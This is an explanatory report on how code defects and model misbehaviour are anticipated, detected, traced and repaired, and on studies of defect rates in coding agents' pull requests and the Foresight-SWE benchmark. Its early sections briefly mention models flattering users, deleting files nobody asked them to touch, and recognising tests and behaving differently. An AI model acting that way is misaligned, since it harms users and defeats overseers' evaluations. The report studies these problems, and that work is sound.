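# Whether AI developers can anticipate and fix the problems their systems create

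## Two kinds of fault and four steps to deal with them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, program code included, from patterns it picked up in a very large body of existing text. Companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic train these models and sell them inside products like chatbots and programming tools. An *AI developer* is a company or group that trains or releases a model or product of this sort. A *programmer* is a person who writes, reviews or maintains software, with or without AI help. (The trade press tends to use "developer" for both, which gets confusing.)

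AI systems go wrong in two ways. A model may write code with a *defect*, or bug, that makes a program do something other than what people want. Or the model itself may behave in a way its developer didn't want, for instance by agreeing with whatever a user says or deleting files that nobody asked it to touch. How well people can anticipate and fix a fault depends a good deal on which kind it is.

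### Faults in code and faults in models

Suppose an online shop adds a student discount and the new code takes ten per cent off twice. Because program code is text, a programmer can open the file, find the line that repeats the discount, delete it, and run the program again to check the price. This might take a minute or a week, but the programmer can always read the code. Deleting one line leaves the text of the others unchanged, even if it changes what some of them do.

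No such line controls a model's behaviour. The core of a model is a long list of numbers, its *weights*, often many billions of them. A comparatively short program multiplies and adds these weights together with numbers representing the user's text to produce a score for each possible next piece of text. Training sets the weights through a huge number of small automatic adjustments. If a chatbot flatters people, the list contains no instruction to flatter that an engineer could delete. The tendency comes from many weights acting together, and those weights also affect other behaviour. Researchers can sometimes find internal patterns that go with a behaviour and strengthen or weaken them, but this is still very different from correcting a line of code. The usual remedy is more training, which changes a great many weights at once.

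The two kinds of fault aren't completely separate. A released product also has a *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. The harness is ordinary text, so when a chatbot misbehaves, the cause may be a badly worded standing instruction that someone can rewrite the same day. A bug in machine-written code can also originate in the model's weights. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026), a review of 126 studies, attributes some of these bugs to the many mistakes in the public code that models learn from. Correcting the shop's discount doesn't change the model that wrote the code, and the model may well make the same mistake for the next shop.

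### From a request to production

The student discount starts as the sentence "Give students ten per cent off." This is a rough *specification*, a statement in words or a formal language of what a program must do. It leaves out whether the discount covers sale items and what happens when a student returns an item.

The programmer gives the sentence to a *coding agent*, a language model set up to read a code base (all the source files of a project), edit files, run commands and submit changes by itself. *Agentic Much?* (2026) contrasts such agents, among them Cursor, Claude Code and Codex, with older code-completion tools, which suggest code while a programmer types. An agent can produce an entire proposed change from a description of the task. For the shop, the agent opens the pricing files, adds the discount and runs the project's tests. A test is a small program that runs part of the software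 on a chosen input and compares the result with the one somebody expected. For example, a basket worth 100 euros should cost a student 90. If a test fails, the agent edits the code and tries again, often with nobody watching.

When the tests pass, the agent bundles its edits into a *commit*, a saved set of changes, and opens a *pull request*, a proposal to add them to the code base after review. The pull request sets off another round of automatic checks. Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* describes this process, called *continuous integration*, in which software builds and tests each change before the project accepts it. The checks can be as trivial as a search for leftover to-do notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*, but they also cover whether the new code breaks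 functions that used to work, which is called a *regression*.

Someone then reads some or all of the change. A *maintainer*, a person responsible for the code base, decides which pull requests to merge into it. Maintainers increasingly have automated help. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a reviewer built on the company's model, Claude, checks every proposed change at Anthropic for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. After the merge, the code moves into *production*, the live system that users depend on. If it fails there, the shop can do a *rollback*, which returns its customers to the earlier version.

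None of this guarantees that the code is right. Suppose the agent's change refunds students the full price of returned goods, though they paid only 90 per cent of it. Nobody wrote a test for refunds, and the maintainer looked at the checkout page, which was fine. The shop finds out at the end of term, when the accounts don't balance. A defect that passes testing and review and appears only later is called a *latent defect*.

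A merge shows only that someone accepted a change, so it is not a reliable sign of quality. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform that hosts much of the world's code, publishes figures on merges. *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT, reports that in September 2026 maintainers merged 90% of agent-assisted pull requests within two weeks, against about 86% of the others. In February the agent-assisted ones had trailed, at 83%. Agents may have improved over those months, but a programmer who directs an agent and then approves its work alone will probably accept most of it.

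### From training to release

An AI developer first trains a model on an enormous collection of text, adjusting the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and on tasks where a scoring system rewards the results the company wants. Any of these stages can introduce unwanted behaviour. For example, if the people who rate answers prefer ones that agree with them, training will tend to produce a model that agrees with people.

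AI developers test what a model does because they can't review changes to its weights the way a maintainer reviews a pull request. An engineer could list every difference between last month's weights and this month's, but the list would run to billions of numbers, and the engineer would learn almost nothing from it about how the model will treat a customer. A *pre-release evaluation* tests a model's behaviour or abilities before users get it. One common result is a *misbehaviour rate*, the share of responses or conversations in which some defined unwanted behaviour occurs.

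Rates of this kind are hard to measure for rare events. A behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a million has about a one per cent chance of appearing in a test of ten thousand conversations, but it would occur about ten times a day in a service that handles ten million conversations daily. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently because of it, which is called *evaluation awareness*. This problem has hardly any parallel in ordinary code such as the shop's discount function, which computes the same price whether or not it is being tested.

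If the results satisfy the AI developer, it releases the model, perhaps to a small group of users at first. A careful company also writes a *monitoring plan* before release, setting out what staff will watch, who will watch it, and what happens when they find a problem. Rollback is possible for models too, if the company still runs the earlier version or can restore it.

The processes for fixing code and fixing models increasingly overlap. Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its stock-market listing that it uses Claude to run experiments, generate and process training data, and automate evaluations and safety audits, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. A bug in a program that prepares training data could therefore cause a quirk in the next model's behaviour, and there may be no obvious way to trace the quirk back to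 the bug. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's related warning to investors that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

### Foreseeing, detecting, explaining and repairing

Whether people "can fix" AI faults is really four questions, because dealing with a fault takes four steps:

- Foreseeing it: stating, before the fault does any harm, what is likely to go wrong, precisely enough for someone to act on it.
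- Detecting it: noticing that the fault is there, whether in a test, in review or in production.
- Finding its cause: working out what produces the fault, down to a line of code, an instruction in the harness or something in the training.
- Repairing it: removing the fault without making another.

Each step needs different knowledge, so skill at one is little evidence of skill at the rest. A programmer can foresee that refund code is likely to contain mistakes and still miss the one in front of them. Anthropic's warning about inherited flaws is also general foresight, since it doesn't identify a flaw in any actual model. Detection needs a standard to compare the program with. If the shop never decided how much a student should get back for a return, no test can flag the wrong amount.

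A fault can also be obvious while its cause stays hidden. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of its training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster, and the model tried one setting after another until it had isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and the company thinks it would normally take two to three days. An Anthropic employee quoted in the same piece describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". The incident is only one example, chosen by the company that sells the model, but it shows that explaining a failure can take much more work than noticing it.

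Repair can lag behind too. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an effort to find security holes in important software, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and the company concluded that the bottleneck had moved from finding holes to patching them. A survey described by Gao and colleagues points the same way, though it covered only 34 practitioners and researchers who use language models to write code, and it recorded impressions rather than measurements. Most of them thought the majority of bug patterns were easy to identify. They found misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases hard to diagnose. Misunderstandings were also harder to repair than other bugs, because the code had been written to do the wrong thing from the start.

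Developers can repair a fault without knowing its cause. Rolling back to last week's version stops the damage at once, but the fault may return with the next release if nobody learns what caused it. Knowing the cause doesn't make a repair safe, either. The programmer who knows exactly why the refund is wrong can still break gift cards while fixing it, if gift cards rely on the same calculation. This risk is harder to contain with models, because the extra training that makes a chatbot flatter users less also adjusts weights that affect how it answers everything else.

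### How much code machines now write

These steps matter to more than specialists because AI developers' own figures suggest that models write much of the software people use. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in October 2024, with human engineers reviewing the result. Anthropic's figure for May 2026 was more than 80% of merged code, up from low single digits before February 2025.

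The two numbers measure different things. Google's covers new code, while Anthropic's covers lines merged to production that its records can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers its figure conservative, partly because the records have gaps and the remaining lines include automatically generated material that no human typed either. Its leadership had put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Other companies' claims are just as hard to compare. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by*, collects several, from 20–30% of the code in Microsoft's repositories to 84% of the code that the financial company Chime ships, and notes that some refer to new code, some to shipped code and some to work that AI only assisted.

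Anthropic's newer figures are higher still. Its listing documents put Claude's share of contributions to its code base in September 2026 at more than 90%. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the company did not define a contribution and acknowledged that no third party had verified several of its operating metrics. Anthropic had earlier reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while the filing gives more than 45 times the 2024 volume per engineer for the third quarter. Either output rose more than fivefold in one quarter or the two figures count different things, and it's hard to tell which without a definition. For Google, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) was still using the April figure in late October.

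Outsiders have doubted such claims before. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, later argued that this hadn't come true even inside Anthropic. If the company's 2026 figures are accurate, the prediction has since come true there, though they don't show that it did so on time.

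Estimates from outside the AI developers are lower and vary widely. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated on average that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. *Agentic Much?* looked for traces of coding agents in 129,134 GitHub projects and estimated that 15.85% to 22.60% of the projects had adopted them, but this doesn't measure how much of the code was written with AI. Among widely relied-upon open-source packages, *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found an explicit sign of AI involvement in 5.32% of commits in July 2026, up from 0.48% eleven months earlier. The true share is presumably higher, because that count misses anyone who uses AI without declaring it. Nobody has measured the share of code written with AI across the whole industry.

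GitHub's figures are probably the best guide to how coding is changing. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that more than 40% of pull requests on the platform in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. GitHub treats this share as a minimum because it counts only the agents it can detect. Agents opened 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. About 87% of them changed more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests, which can give reviewers more to check in each. GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, told Bhatia in *‘We see more developers building and pushing way more projects’* that the real challenges in software have been deciding what to build and "knowing whether you have built it correctly". At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code,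 human review has already become a bottleneck.

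## Kinds and rates of defects in machine-written code

Researchers can't count a program's defects directly because some haven't been found yet. Instead, they count traces that defects leave, such as later corrections, and they disagree about whether coding agents leave more of these traces than people do. Agents look about as good as people or better on some measures and somewhat worse on others, and the ranking of individual agents also changes with the measure. How the traces are counted helps explain the disagreement.

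### How researchers count

Most studies begin with pull requests labelled as involving an AI agent. Many use AIDev, a public dataset of nearly a million pull requests from five agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin, which works with less supervision than the others. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes the labelling rules. They identify Codex, Copilot and Cursor by the name of the branch (a separate line of work in a code base) that holds the change, Devin by the account it submits from, and Claude Code by a note that credits Claude as co-author. A label shows that an agent took part but not who wrote each line, and the rules miss any pull request from which the user removed these traces.

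Researchers then follow the merged changes. They may look for a *revert* (a commit that undoes an earlier one) or a later pull request that fixes something, or record how long the new lines stay unmodified. These are all rough measures of defects. A shop might revert a student discount because it costs too much, and a line may change because somebody extended a feature. The measures also miss defects that nobody reports, such as a wrong refund that no customer complains about.

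Another approach starts from the fix and works backwards. If a programmer corrects a faulty line in June and the project's history shows that someone last changed it in March, the method attributes the bug to the March commit. The standard version, the SZZ algorithm, has trouble with omissions, because a fix that only adds a missing check changes no old line to trace. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) collects other known errors. For 6% to 13% of bug fixes, the result depends on which program compares the old and new files. Many of the lines SZZ flags come from harmless tidying, and people misclassify about a third of bug reports. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared how often 2,275 merged agent pull requests and 2,275 human ones from popular Python projects were linked to commits that introduced bugs. Subject to the caveats about SZZ, the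 agents' record was similar or slightly better, and most differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

Reading the changes by hand is slower but catches many false alarms. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) first used an automatic filter to find merged agent pull requests that seemed to have been fixed later. The filter looked for a later pull request that carried a "fix" tag, touched at least one of the same files and merged within 30 days. It flagged 22.9% of the agents' merges. Human readers and a language model then checked whether the later change really corrected the earlier one, and they confirmed fixes for only 4.5% of the agents' merges, about a fifth of those flagged. The two human readers agreed on 45 of 50 sample pairs. The language model did most of the judging, and a later check found that it was right about 90% of the fixes it had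 confirmed. The 4.5% is a reasonable count of prompt, visible fixes, but it is probably well below the share of merges that contain a defect, because it leaves out defects that were discovered slowly or fixed in other files.

### The 90-day study

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared 37,623 pull requests opened in 2,807 GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Agents opened 33,596 of them and humans opened 4,027. For each merged pull request, he collected 90 days of later activity on the file it changed most.

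Kraishan searched 1.35 million added lines of Python, JavaScript and TypeScript for *security smells*, which are patterns that often accompany a vulnerability, such as a password written directly into the code. At least one smell appeared in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. The rate varied by agent, from 1.6% for Cursor and 2.5% for Codex to 9.5% for Claude Code. But Claude Code's typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a human's, so it had far more lines in which a smell could appear. Per line of code, every agent's rate differed negligibly from the human rate.

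The smells fall into eight vulnerability classes, two of which were clearly rarer in agent code. Passwords and other credentials appeared in 0.9% of agent pull requests and 2.2% of human ones, while constructs that run text as program code appeared in 0.2% and 0.8%. No class was reliably more common in agent code overall, although credential smells appeared in 3.3% of Claude Code's pull requests, compared with 0.5% for Codex and Cursor. I would treat all these numbers as rough. A pattern search can't show that an attacker could exploit a smell, and it misses flaws such as a page that shows one customer another customer's orders. An early version of one search pattern also matched ordinary import lines, which inflated the count for its class about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it.

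Differences in style were larger. Codex left fewer to-do notes and over-long lines than people did. Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor usually commented their code, while the median change from Codex, Devin or a human contained no comment lines. Claude Code wrote the most deeply nested code.

For later maintenance, Kraishan divided the number of follow-up commits by the size of the original change:

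churn = 100 × follow-up commits ÷ lines changed

Median churn, the number of follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for humans. This measure favours large changes, because a single follow-up commit gives a 495-line change a churn of 0.2 and a 52-line change a churn of 1.9. Claude Code had only a negligible advantage over humans in the raw number of follow-up commits. No agent's code needed measurably more follow-up per line than human code.

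The agents differed more clearly in how often their changes were reverted. Maintainers reverted 6.1% of merged Codex changes, 11.5% of human ones and 14.5% of Devin's. Kraishan compares these rates using *odds ratios*. The odds of a revert are the share of changes reverted divided by the share not reverted, or 6.1/93.9 for Codex and 11.5/88.5 for humans. Codex's odds were half the human odds, and Devin's were 1.31 times the human odds. The other three agents were statistically indistinguishable from humans. These results are the main support for his conclusion that agents differ more from one another than from humans on several measures.

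The conclusion seems plausible to me, but the revert figures are weaker evidence for it than they appear. The human pull requests come from 810 projects, and only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests come from those same projects. But the revert comparison includes 23,248 merged agent changes, 17,756 of them from Codex, so at least 8,000 of the Codex changes must come from projects with no human changes in the sample. If maintainers in those projects rarely revert anything, Codex will have a low revert rate whatever the quality of its code. Kraishan also identified reverts by the wording of later commit messages on the most-changed file, so some of those reverts may have undone somebody else's work.

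### A different measure, a different ranking

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used the same dataset and got a result less favorable to agents. Within 30 days, 3.68% of merged agent pull requests had a confirmed fix, against 2.34% of human ones, a difference of about 13 per thousand merges. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests. Only 74 agent merges and 95 human merges had fixes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.10 to 2.39, so the true odds for agents could be slightly higher than for humans or more than double.

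The table's first three columns of figures come from Kraishan's data (the share merged is calculated by dividing his counts), and the last comes from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues.

| Author | Share merged | Median lines changed | Revert within 90 days | Confirmed fix within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 63 | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 96 | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Devin | 54% | 61 | 14.5% | 3.7% |
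| Copilot | 43% | 76 | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 495 | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Human | 76% | 52 | 11.5% | 2.3% |

Codex has the lowest revert rate but the highest fix rate, so whether it looks like the best or worst agent depends on which rate is treated as the "defect rate". Perhaps its users prefer to patch faulty changes rather than undo them, or perhaps the two samples contain different projects. The fix rates for Cursor and Claude Code are based on only 153 and 63 merges, respectively, and the human fix rate covers a slightly shorter period than the agents' rates.

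Rahman and colleagues tested how much such results depend on the researcher's choices. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests, noted when somebody modified each line, and analysed the data in 88 ways, varying, for example, whether they counted lines or whole pull requests. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly Copilot, went unmodified for longer than human code under most of these choices. The results for Devin were less consistent. When the researchers treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across projects found that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, the number fell to 3, which is no more than randomly shuffling the human and Devin labels would produce. They found no difference when they compared code within the same projects.

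A programmer who reformats a 2,000-line file makes one decision, but a line-by-line analysis records 2,000 modifications. *From Observation to Explanation* (2026) inferred from stability figures of this kind that something in how autonomous agents generate code makes it structurally defective. I don't think that inference is safe, given how easily the Devin result disappears.

Results also depend on how a study classifies the reasons for a change. Rahman and colleagues compared simple keyword rules, which might treat any commit message containing "fix" as a bug fix, with 618 labels assigned by people. The rules matched the human labels poorly, and Devin's code appeared to need changes for different reasons than human code only when the team used the rules. Labels from language models matched people's labels about as well as two people's labels matched each other. The team also re-ran five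 published study designs on its own data, and in every case changing a single choice altered the result.

### What goes wrong in the code

The literature review by Gao and colleagues found that studies of AI-generated code most often report functional bugs, such as wrong results, and stability bugs, such as crashes. It attributes a substantial share of these to *hallucination*, in which a model makes up something that doesn't exist, for instance a function. These are counts of what researchers reported, so they don't give the chance that any particular piece of code is faulty. Three invented faults in the shop's student discount show how different such bugs can be:

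```python
def student_price(basket):
    return basket.apply_rate(0.9)   # crashes: baskets have no apply_rate

def refund(item):
    return item.full_price          # wrong: the student paid 90% of this

def discount(code):
    try:
        return DISCOUNTS[code]
    except KeyError:
        return 0                    # hides a mistyped discount code
```

The first function calls an operation the model made up, so it fails as soon as it runs. The second contains the earlier refund mistake and runs without an error. The third looks careful because it handles an error, but it silently turns a typing mistake by the shop's staff into "no discount". Only someone who knows what the shop wants would recognise the second and third as bugs.

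Made-up names may be a fairly small part of the problem for current agents, despite the attention they get. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) checked the statements agents made while working on a task. Only 11.3% of the confirmed false statements referred to a wrong or nonexistent object. Most described real parts of the code incorrectly. Agents were wrong in 4.8% to 8.1% of their statements about what the task required, depending on the model, and in at least 10.2% of their statements about the existing code or the effect of their own changes. Two-thirds of the errors about requirements concerned scope, such as applying a student discount to gift cards when the request covered only goods. A false statement about real code is harder to spot than a made-up name because a reader has to trace what the code does.

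This fits what programmers report from their own work. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) groups practitioners' complaints by theme, including 23 entries for code that overlooks the project's requirements, 20 for incorrect, made-up or irrelevant code, 9 for slow code and 7 for trouble with debugging. The tally shows which problems people notice, but it can't give a defect rate because it doesn't count the code that worked.

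Lightrun, New Relic and other companies that sell debugging and monitoring tools also publish surveys about faults in AI-written code, as does Sonar, which sells code-checking software. In these surveys, managers and other technology staff estimate how often AI-written code causes trouble, but nobody inspects the code to check their estimates. The sellers have an interest in the results, because customers who worry about AI-written code have more reason to buy their products. The respondents could still be right, but their answers are evidence of how worried companies are and shouldn't be included in a comparison of defect rates.

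### Design faults and later changes

Code can do what its users want and still be designed in a way that makes it hard to maintain. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Kashif, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ten complete projects that Cursor built from detailed descriptions, with a person guiding it feature by feature. The projects averaged 16,965 lines of code and scored an average of 91% for functional correctness in manual checks. Two commercial analysis tools still flagged many design issues in the code. CodeScene flagged 1,305 and SonarQube 3,193, not counting 1,612 SonarQube warnings that the researchers rejected as false alarms.

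Duplicated code, overly long and complicated functions, and poor error handling were among the most common issues. For example, if the agent writes the discount calculation once for the checkout and again for the invoice, the shop may later raise the discount to 15% in one place and forget the other. The duplication isn't a functional bug when the agent writes it, but it makes a future one likely.

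SonarQube's total is roughly 19 issues per thousand lines, but Kashif and colleagues had no human-written versions of the same ten projects to compare it with. The two tools agreed on only 133 issues, so what counts as a "design issue" depends heavily on the tool. Kashif and colleagues cite an earlier study by He and colleagues that compared GitHub projects that adopted Cursor with similar ones that didn't. It found a temporary increase in development speed and a lasting rise in complexity and in warnings from analysis tools. This is better evidence that agents make design worse in practice, although the projects chose whether to adopt Cursor.

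Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, ran a more controlled test. They took real programming tasks from four benchmarks and removed the bodies of some existing functions. An agent rewrote the functions, and the researchers kept only versions that passed all the tests of existing behaviour. An agent then attempted the original task twice, once with the rewritten functions in place and once with the human-written ones. Since both versions had passed the same tests, any difference in success should come from qualities those tests didn't measure.

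In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agents did worse when they built on agent code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for the Chinese model GLM 4.7 on a set of long, multi-file tasks. Averaged over the four models, success fell by about 4 points on bug fixes and 8 points on refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Among the exceptions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet did 6.2 points better on agent code in one benchmark, but that comparison had only 16 tasks, so the difference amounts to one task.

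Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were the best predictors of the gap, while standard measures of complexity mostly failed to explain it. For example, the human version of the shop's `discount` function might stop with an error on an unknown discount code, while the agent's version returns zero. Both could pass every existing test, but a later feature that relies on the error to warn staff about mistyped codes would work only with the human version.

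I find this the most convincing evidence that agent code has a hidden drawback, though the experiment has limits. Patel and colleagues ran each combination only once per task. Agents did all the follow-on work, so the results may not hold for human programmers. The human versions also come from public projects that the models may have seen in training, which would make human code easier for them to build on. Maintaining code over months or years, with many changes building on one another, is a harder test than a single follow-on task.

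### Whether the comparison with people is fair

Agents and people get different work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that programmers mostly give agents repetitive, well-structured tasks. If agents get the easier tasks and still produce about as many defects as people, they may well be worse at any given task. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents and people within the same project, which removes differences between projects but not differences in the tasks each is given. No study here randomly assigned tasks to agents and humans and then followed the code into production.

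Studies of merged code also leave out code that maintainers rejected. As the table shows, maintainers merged 83% of Codex's pull requests but only 43% of Copilot's, so these studies miss most of Copilot's work. According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, unmerged pull requests tend to be larger and touch more files, and they often fail the project's automatic checks. Studies of merged code also miss defects that are fixed during review. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), maintainers accepted about 55% of agent pull requests and 59% of human ones without revision, and bug fixes were the most common kind of revision to the agents' work, at 47.7%. A low defect rate after merging may therefore be due to the reviewers as much as to the agent.

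The labels are unreliable in both directions. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a company project in which 29% of commits credit an AI co-author, but only two of the five programmers add that credit, so agents must have contributed to more than 29% of commits. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) first checked commit messages and account names, then found 24% more agent-assisted commits by searching pull requests. Researchers could try to recognise unlabelled agent work by its style. In *Agent or Human?* (2026), Claude Code's typical commit message was 73 words long and a human's was 10, but users can ask for shorter messages, and the code itself differed less.

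Any unlabelled agent work ends up in the human group and makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose 4% of agent changes and 2% of human changes needed a fix, and a quarter of the "human" changes actually came from agents. The human group's measured rate would then be 2.5%, and agent changes would appear 1.6 times as likely to need a fix when they are actually twice as likely. The agent group is mixed too, because people are responsible for some of the good work and some of the bugs in "agent code". In *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), people intervened in 42% of Copilot's pull requests. Even among the merged ones where nobody had intervened, programmers had added commits to 38%.

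These findings may also be out of date. The pull requests in Kraishan's study and in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study date from July 2025 or earlier, and AI developers have replaced the underlying models several times since. Newer agents may make fewer mistakes per task, but people also give them larger and harder tasks, so it isn't clear whether the defect rate per merged change has risen or fallen.

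## Whether coding agents foresee the defects they introduce

Revert rates and fix rates measure defects that have already reached the code base. A coding agent could also prevent a defect by noticing, while it works, that its change will break something the request doesn't mention. In tests, agents seldom do this, although they can usually repair the same defect once somebody describes it. These tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In some, agents get an ordinary programming task that contains a trap. In others, they are told to search existing code for bugs.

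### A benchmark made from pairs of changes

A contributor to pytest, a widely used tool for running Python tests, changed how it recognises a *virtual environment*, a folder that holds a project's own Python set-up and installed packages. Pytest should skip these folders when it looks for tests, because the packages inside often include their own tests. The new code looked for a standard marker file, and the project merged it after it passed its tests and a review. But conda, a popular tool for creating environments, didn't create that file, so pytest began collecting tests from packages that conda users had installed. The problem surfaced 23 days after the merge, and a second pull request fixed it two days later.

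*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao et al., 2026) uses this case to introduce Foresight-SWE, a benchmark of 212 similar pairs of pull requests. In each pair, the first pull request does its stated job but leaves a defect, which the second repairs. An agent gets the code as it stood before the first pull request and a description of the first task. The researchers then run the tests from both pull requests on the agent's code. In the pytest case, an agent would succeed only if its new detection worked with the marker file and also recognised conda environments, which nobody had asked about.

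The team began with 11,609 candidate pairs from 35 open-source projects in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. Maintainers had sometimes named the pull request that caused a bug, but for more than 90% of the pairs the team had to trace it with the SZZ algorithm. The researchers then narrowed the pairs down in four steps:

1. Language models judged whether the second pull request repaired a real defect that a programmer could have anticipated, and whether the first had caused it. They rejected pairs in which the second added a feature, tidied code or simply withdrew the first. This step, with some requirements about dates and test files, left 2,262 pairs.
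2. The team rebuilt each project as it stood before and after each pull request and ran the tests. The second pull request's tests had to fail on the code that the first one produced, which confirmed that the defect was already there. This left 815.
3. A language model wrote a description of the first task. The team dropped a pair if the description was too vague, dictated the faulty approach or gave away the defect. This left 492.
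4. The team drew a sample of 212.

The judging in the first step matters because SZZ is unreliable. In a test on 262 bugs whose cause a maintainer had identified, SZZ picked the wrong pull request for 34%. Among the pairs the judges kept, the error rate was 7.8%. A co-author who hadn't helped build the benchmark checked a tenth of its cases and found about 91% clearly valid. A few of the 212 cases are probably doubtful, but not enough to change the main results.

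The main score is the *foresight resolve rate*:

foresight resolve rate = cases in which the agent passes all tests of the original task and all tests of the later repair ÷ all cases

The original task's tests check that the new behaviour works and that old features still do. The ordinary *resolve rate* uses only these tests. An agent that never touches pytest's environment detection can't break it for conda users, so requiring agents to pass both the original task's tests and the later repair's tests stops them from scoring well by doing nothing. Leaving code untouched may be why weak models did well on a looser measure, the average share of the repair's tests that an agent passed. Qwen3.5-27B completed only 18% of the original tasks but scored 26% on that measure, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed 84% of the tasks and scored 24%.

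### How often agents avoided the later defect

On average, the eleven models completed the original task in 60.7% of cases, but completed it and avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. Claude Opus 5 did both most often, in 52 of the 212 cases (24.5%). Qwen3.8 Flash Next completed the most tasks, 92.0%, but did both in only 20.8% of cases.

These scores are low partly because the agents failed some of the original tasks. Opus 5 completed 165 tasks, so it avoided the later defect in 32% of the tasks it finished. But completing more tasks was not associated with better foresight. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 171 and avoided the later defect in only 14% of them.

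All eleven models failed one case that the real project repaired by changing a single line. The task was to reorder the steps in which a Python library builds a class from its declared fields. The library's users often supplied a *generator*, which produces values one at a time and has nothing left after the first reading. The new order made the library read it twice. The online shop could make the same mistake with its discounted prices:

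```python
prices = (p * 0.9 for p in basket)   # a generator
largest = max(prices)                # reads every price
total = sum(prices)                  # 0, because no prices are left
```

This code charges the customer nothing and gives no error message. Patel and colleagues call such a defect *silent*, and one that stops the program with an error *loud*. Agents averaged a foresight resolve rate of 18.5% on loud defects and 12.5% on silent ones. Differences in the original tasks explain little of this gap, because agents completed them at similar rates, 63% in the loud cases and 59% in the silent ones. Silent defects were also more common, making up 129 of the 212 cases.

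Agents did worst on the defects that a language model estimated would take a programmer longest to repair. Their foresight resolve rate was 18.3% for repairs estimated at under 15 minutes and 2.1% for those estimated at over an hour, although they completed the original tasks about equally often in both groups.

The agents could repair most of these defects once they were described. Patel and colleagues gave five of the models a description of the second task and its starting code, and the models repaired 91.2% of the defects on average. Their average foresight resolve rate was 19.9%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the foresight rate also requires an agent to complete the original task, which is usually the larger job (a median of 99 changed lines, against 15 for the repair). But the five models completed the original task 74.5% of the time. If they had also handled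 the later defect 91.2% of the time, and the two outcomes were independent, they would have done both in roughly 68% of cases, more than three times the actual rate.

### Asking for foresight

Perhaps agents don't look for hidden defects because nobody tells them to. Patel and colleagues tried two remedies on three models. The first was a longer prompt that told the agent to read how the rest of the project used the code and work out which unstated cases its change would have to handle. The prompt told the agent to do this before, during and after the work, and not to redesign unrelated code. The second was self-review, in which the agent ran its harness's built-in review command on its finished change and fixed any problems it found.

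| Model | Remedy | Completed the original task | Also avoided the later defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 84.4% | 18.4% |
| | Prompt | 82.5% | 31.6% |
| | Self-review | 69.8% | 24.1% |
| | Both | 70.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | 77.8% | 24.5% |
| | Prompt | 75.5% | 32.5% |
| | Self-review | 68.4% | 35.8% |
| | Both | 64.6% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 59.9% | 17.0% |
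| | Prompt | 44.8% | 13.7% |
| | Self-review | 57.1% | 18.4% |
| | Both | 42.5% | 14.2% |

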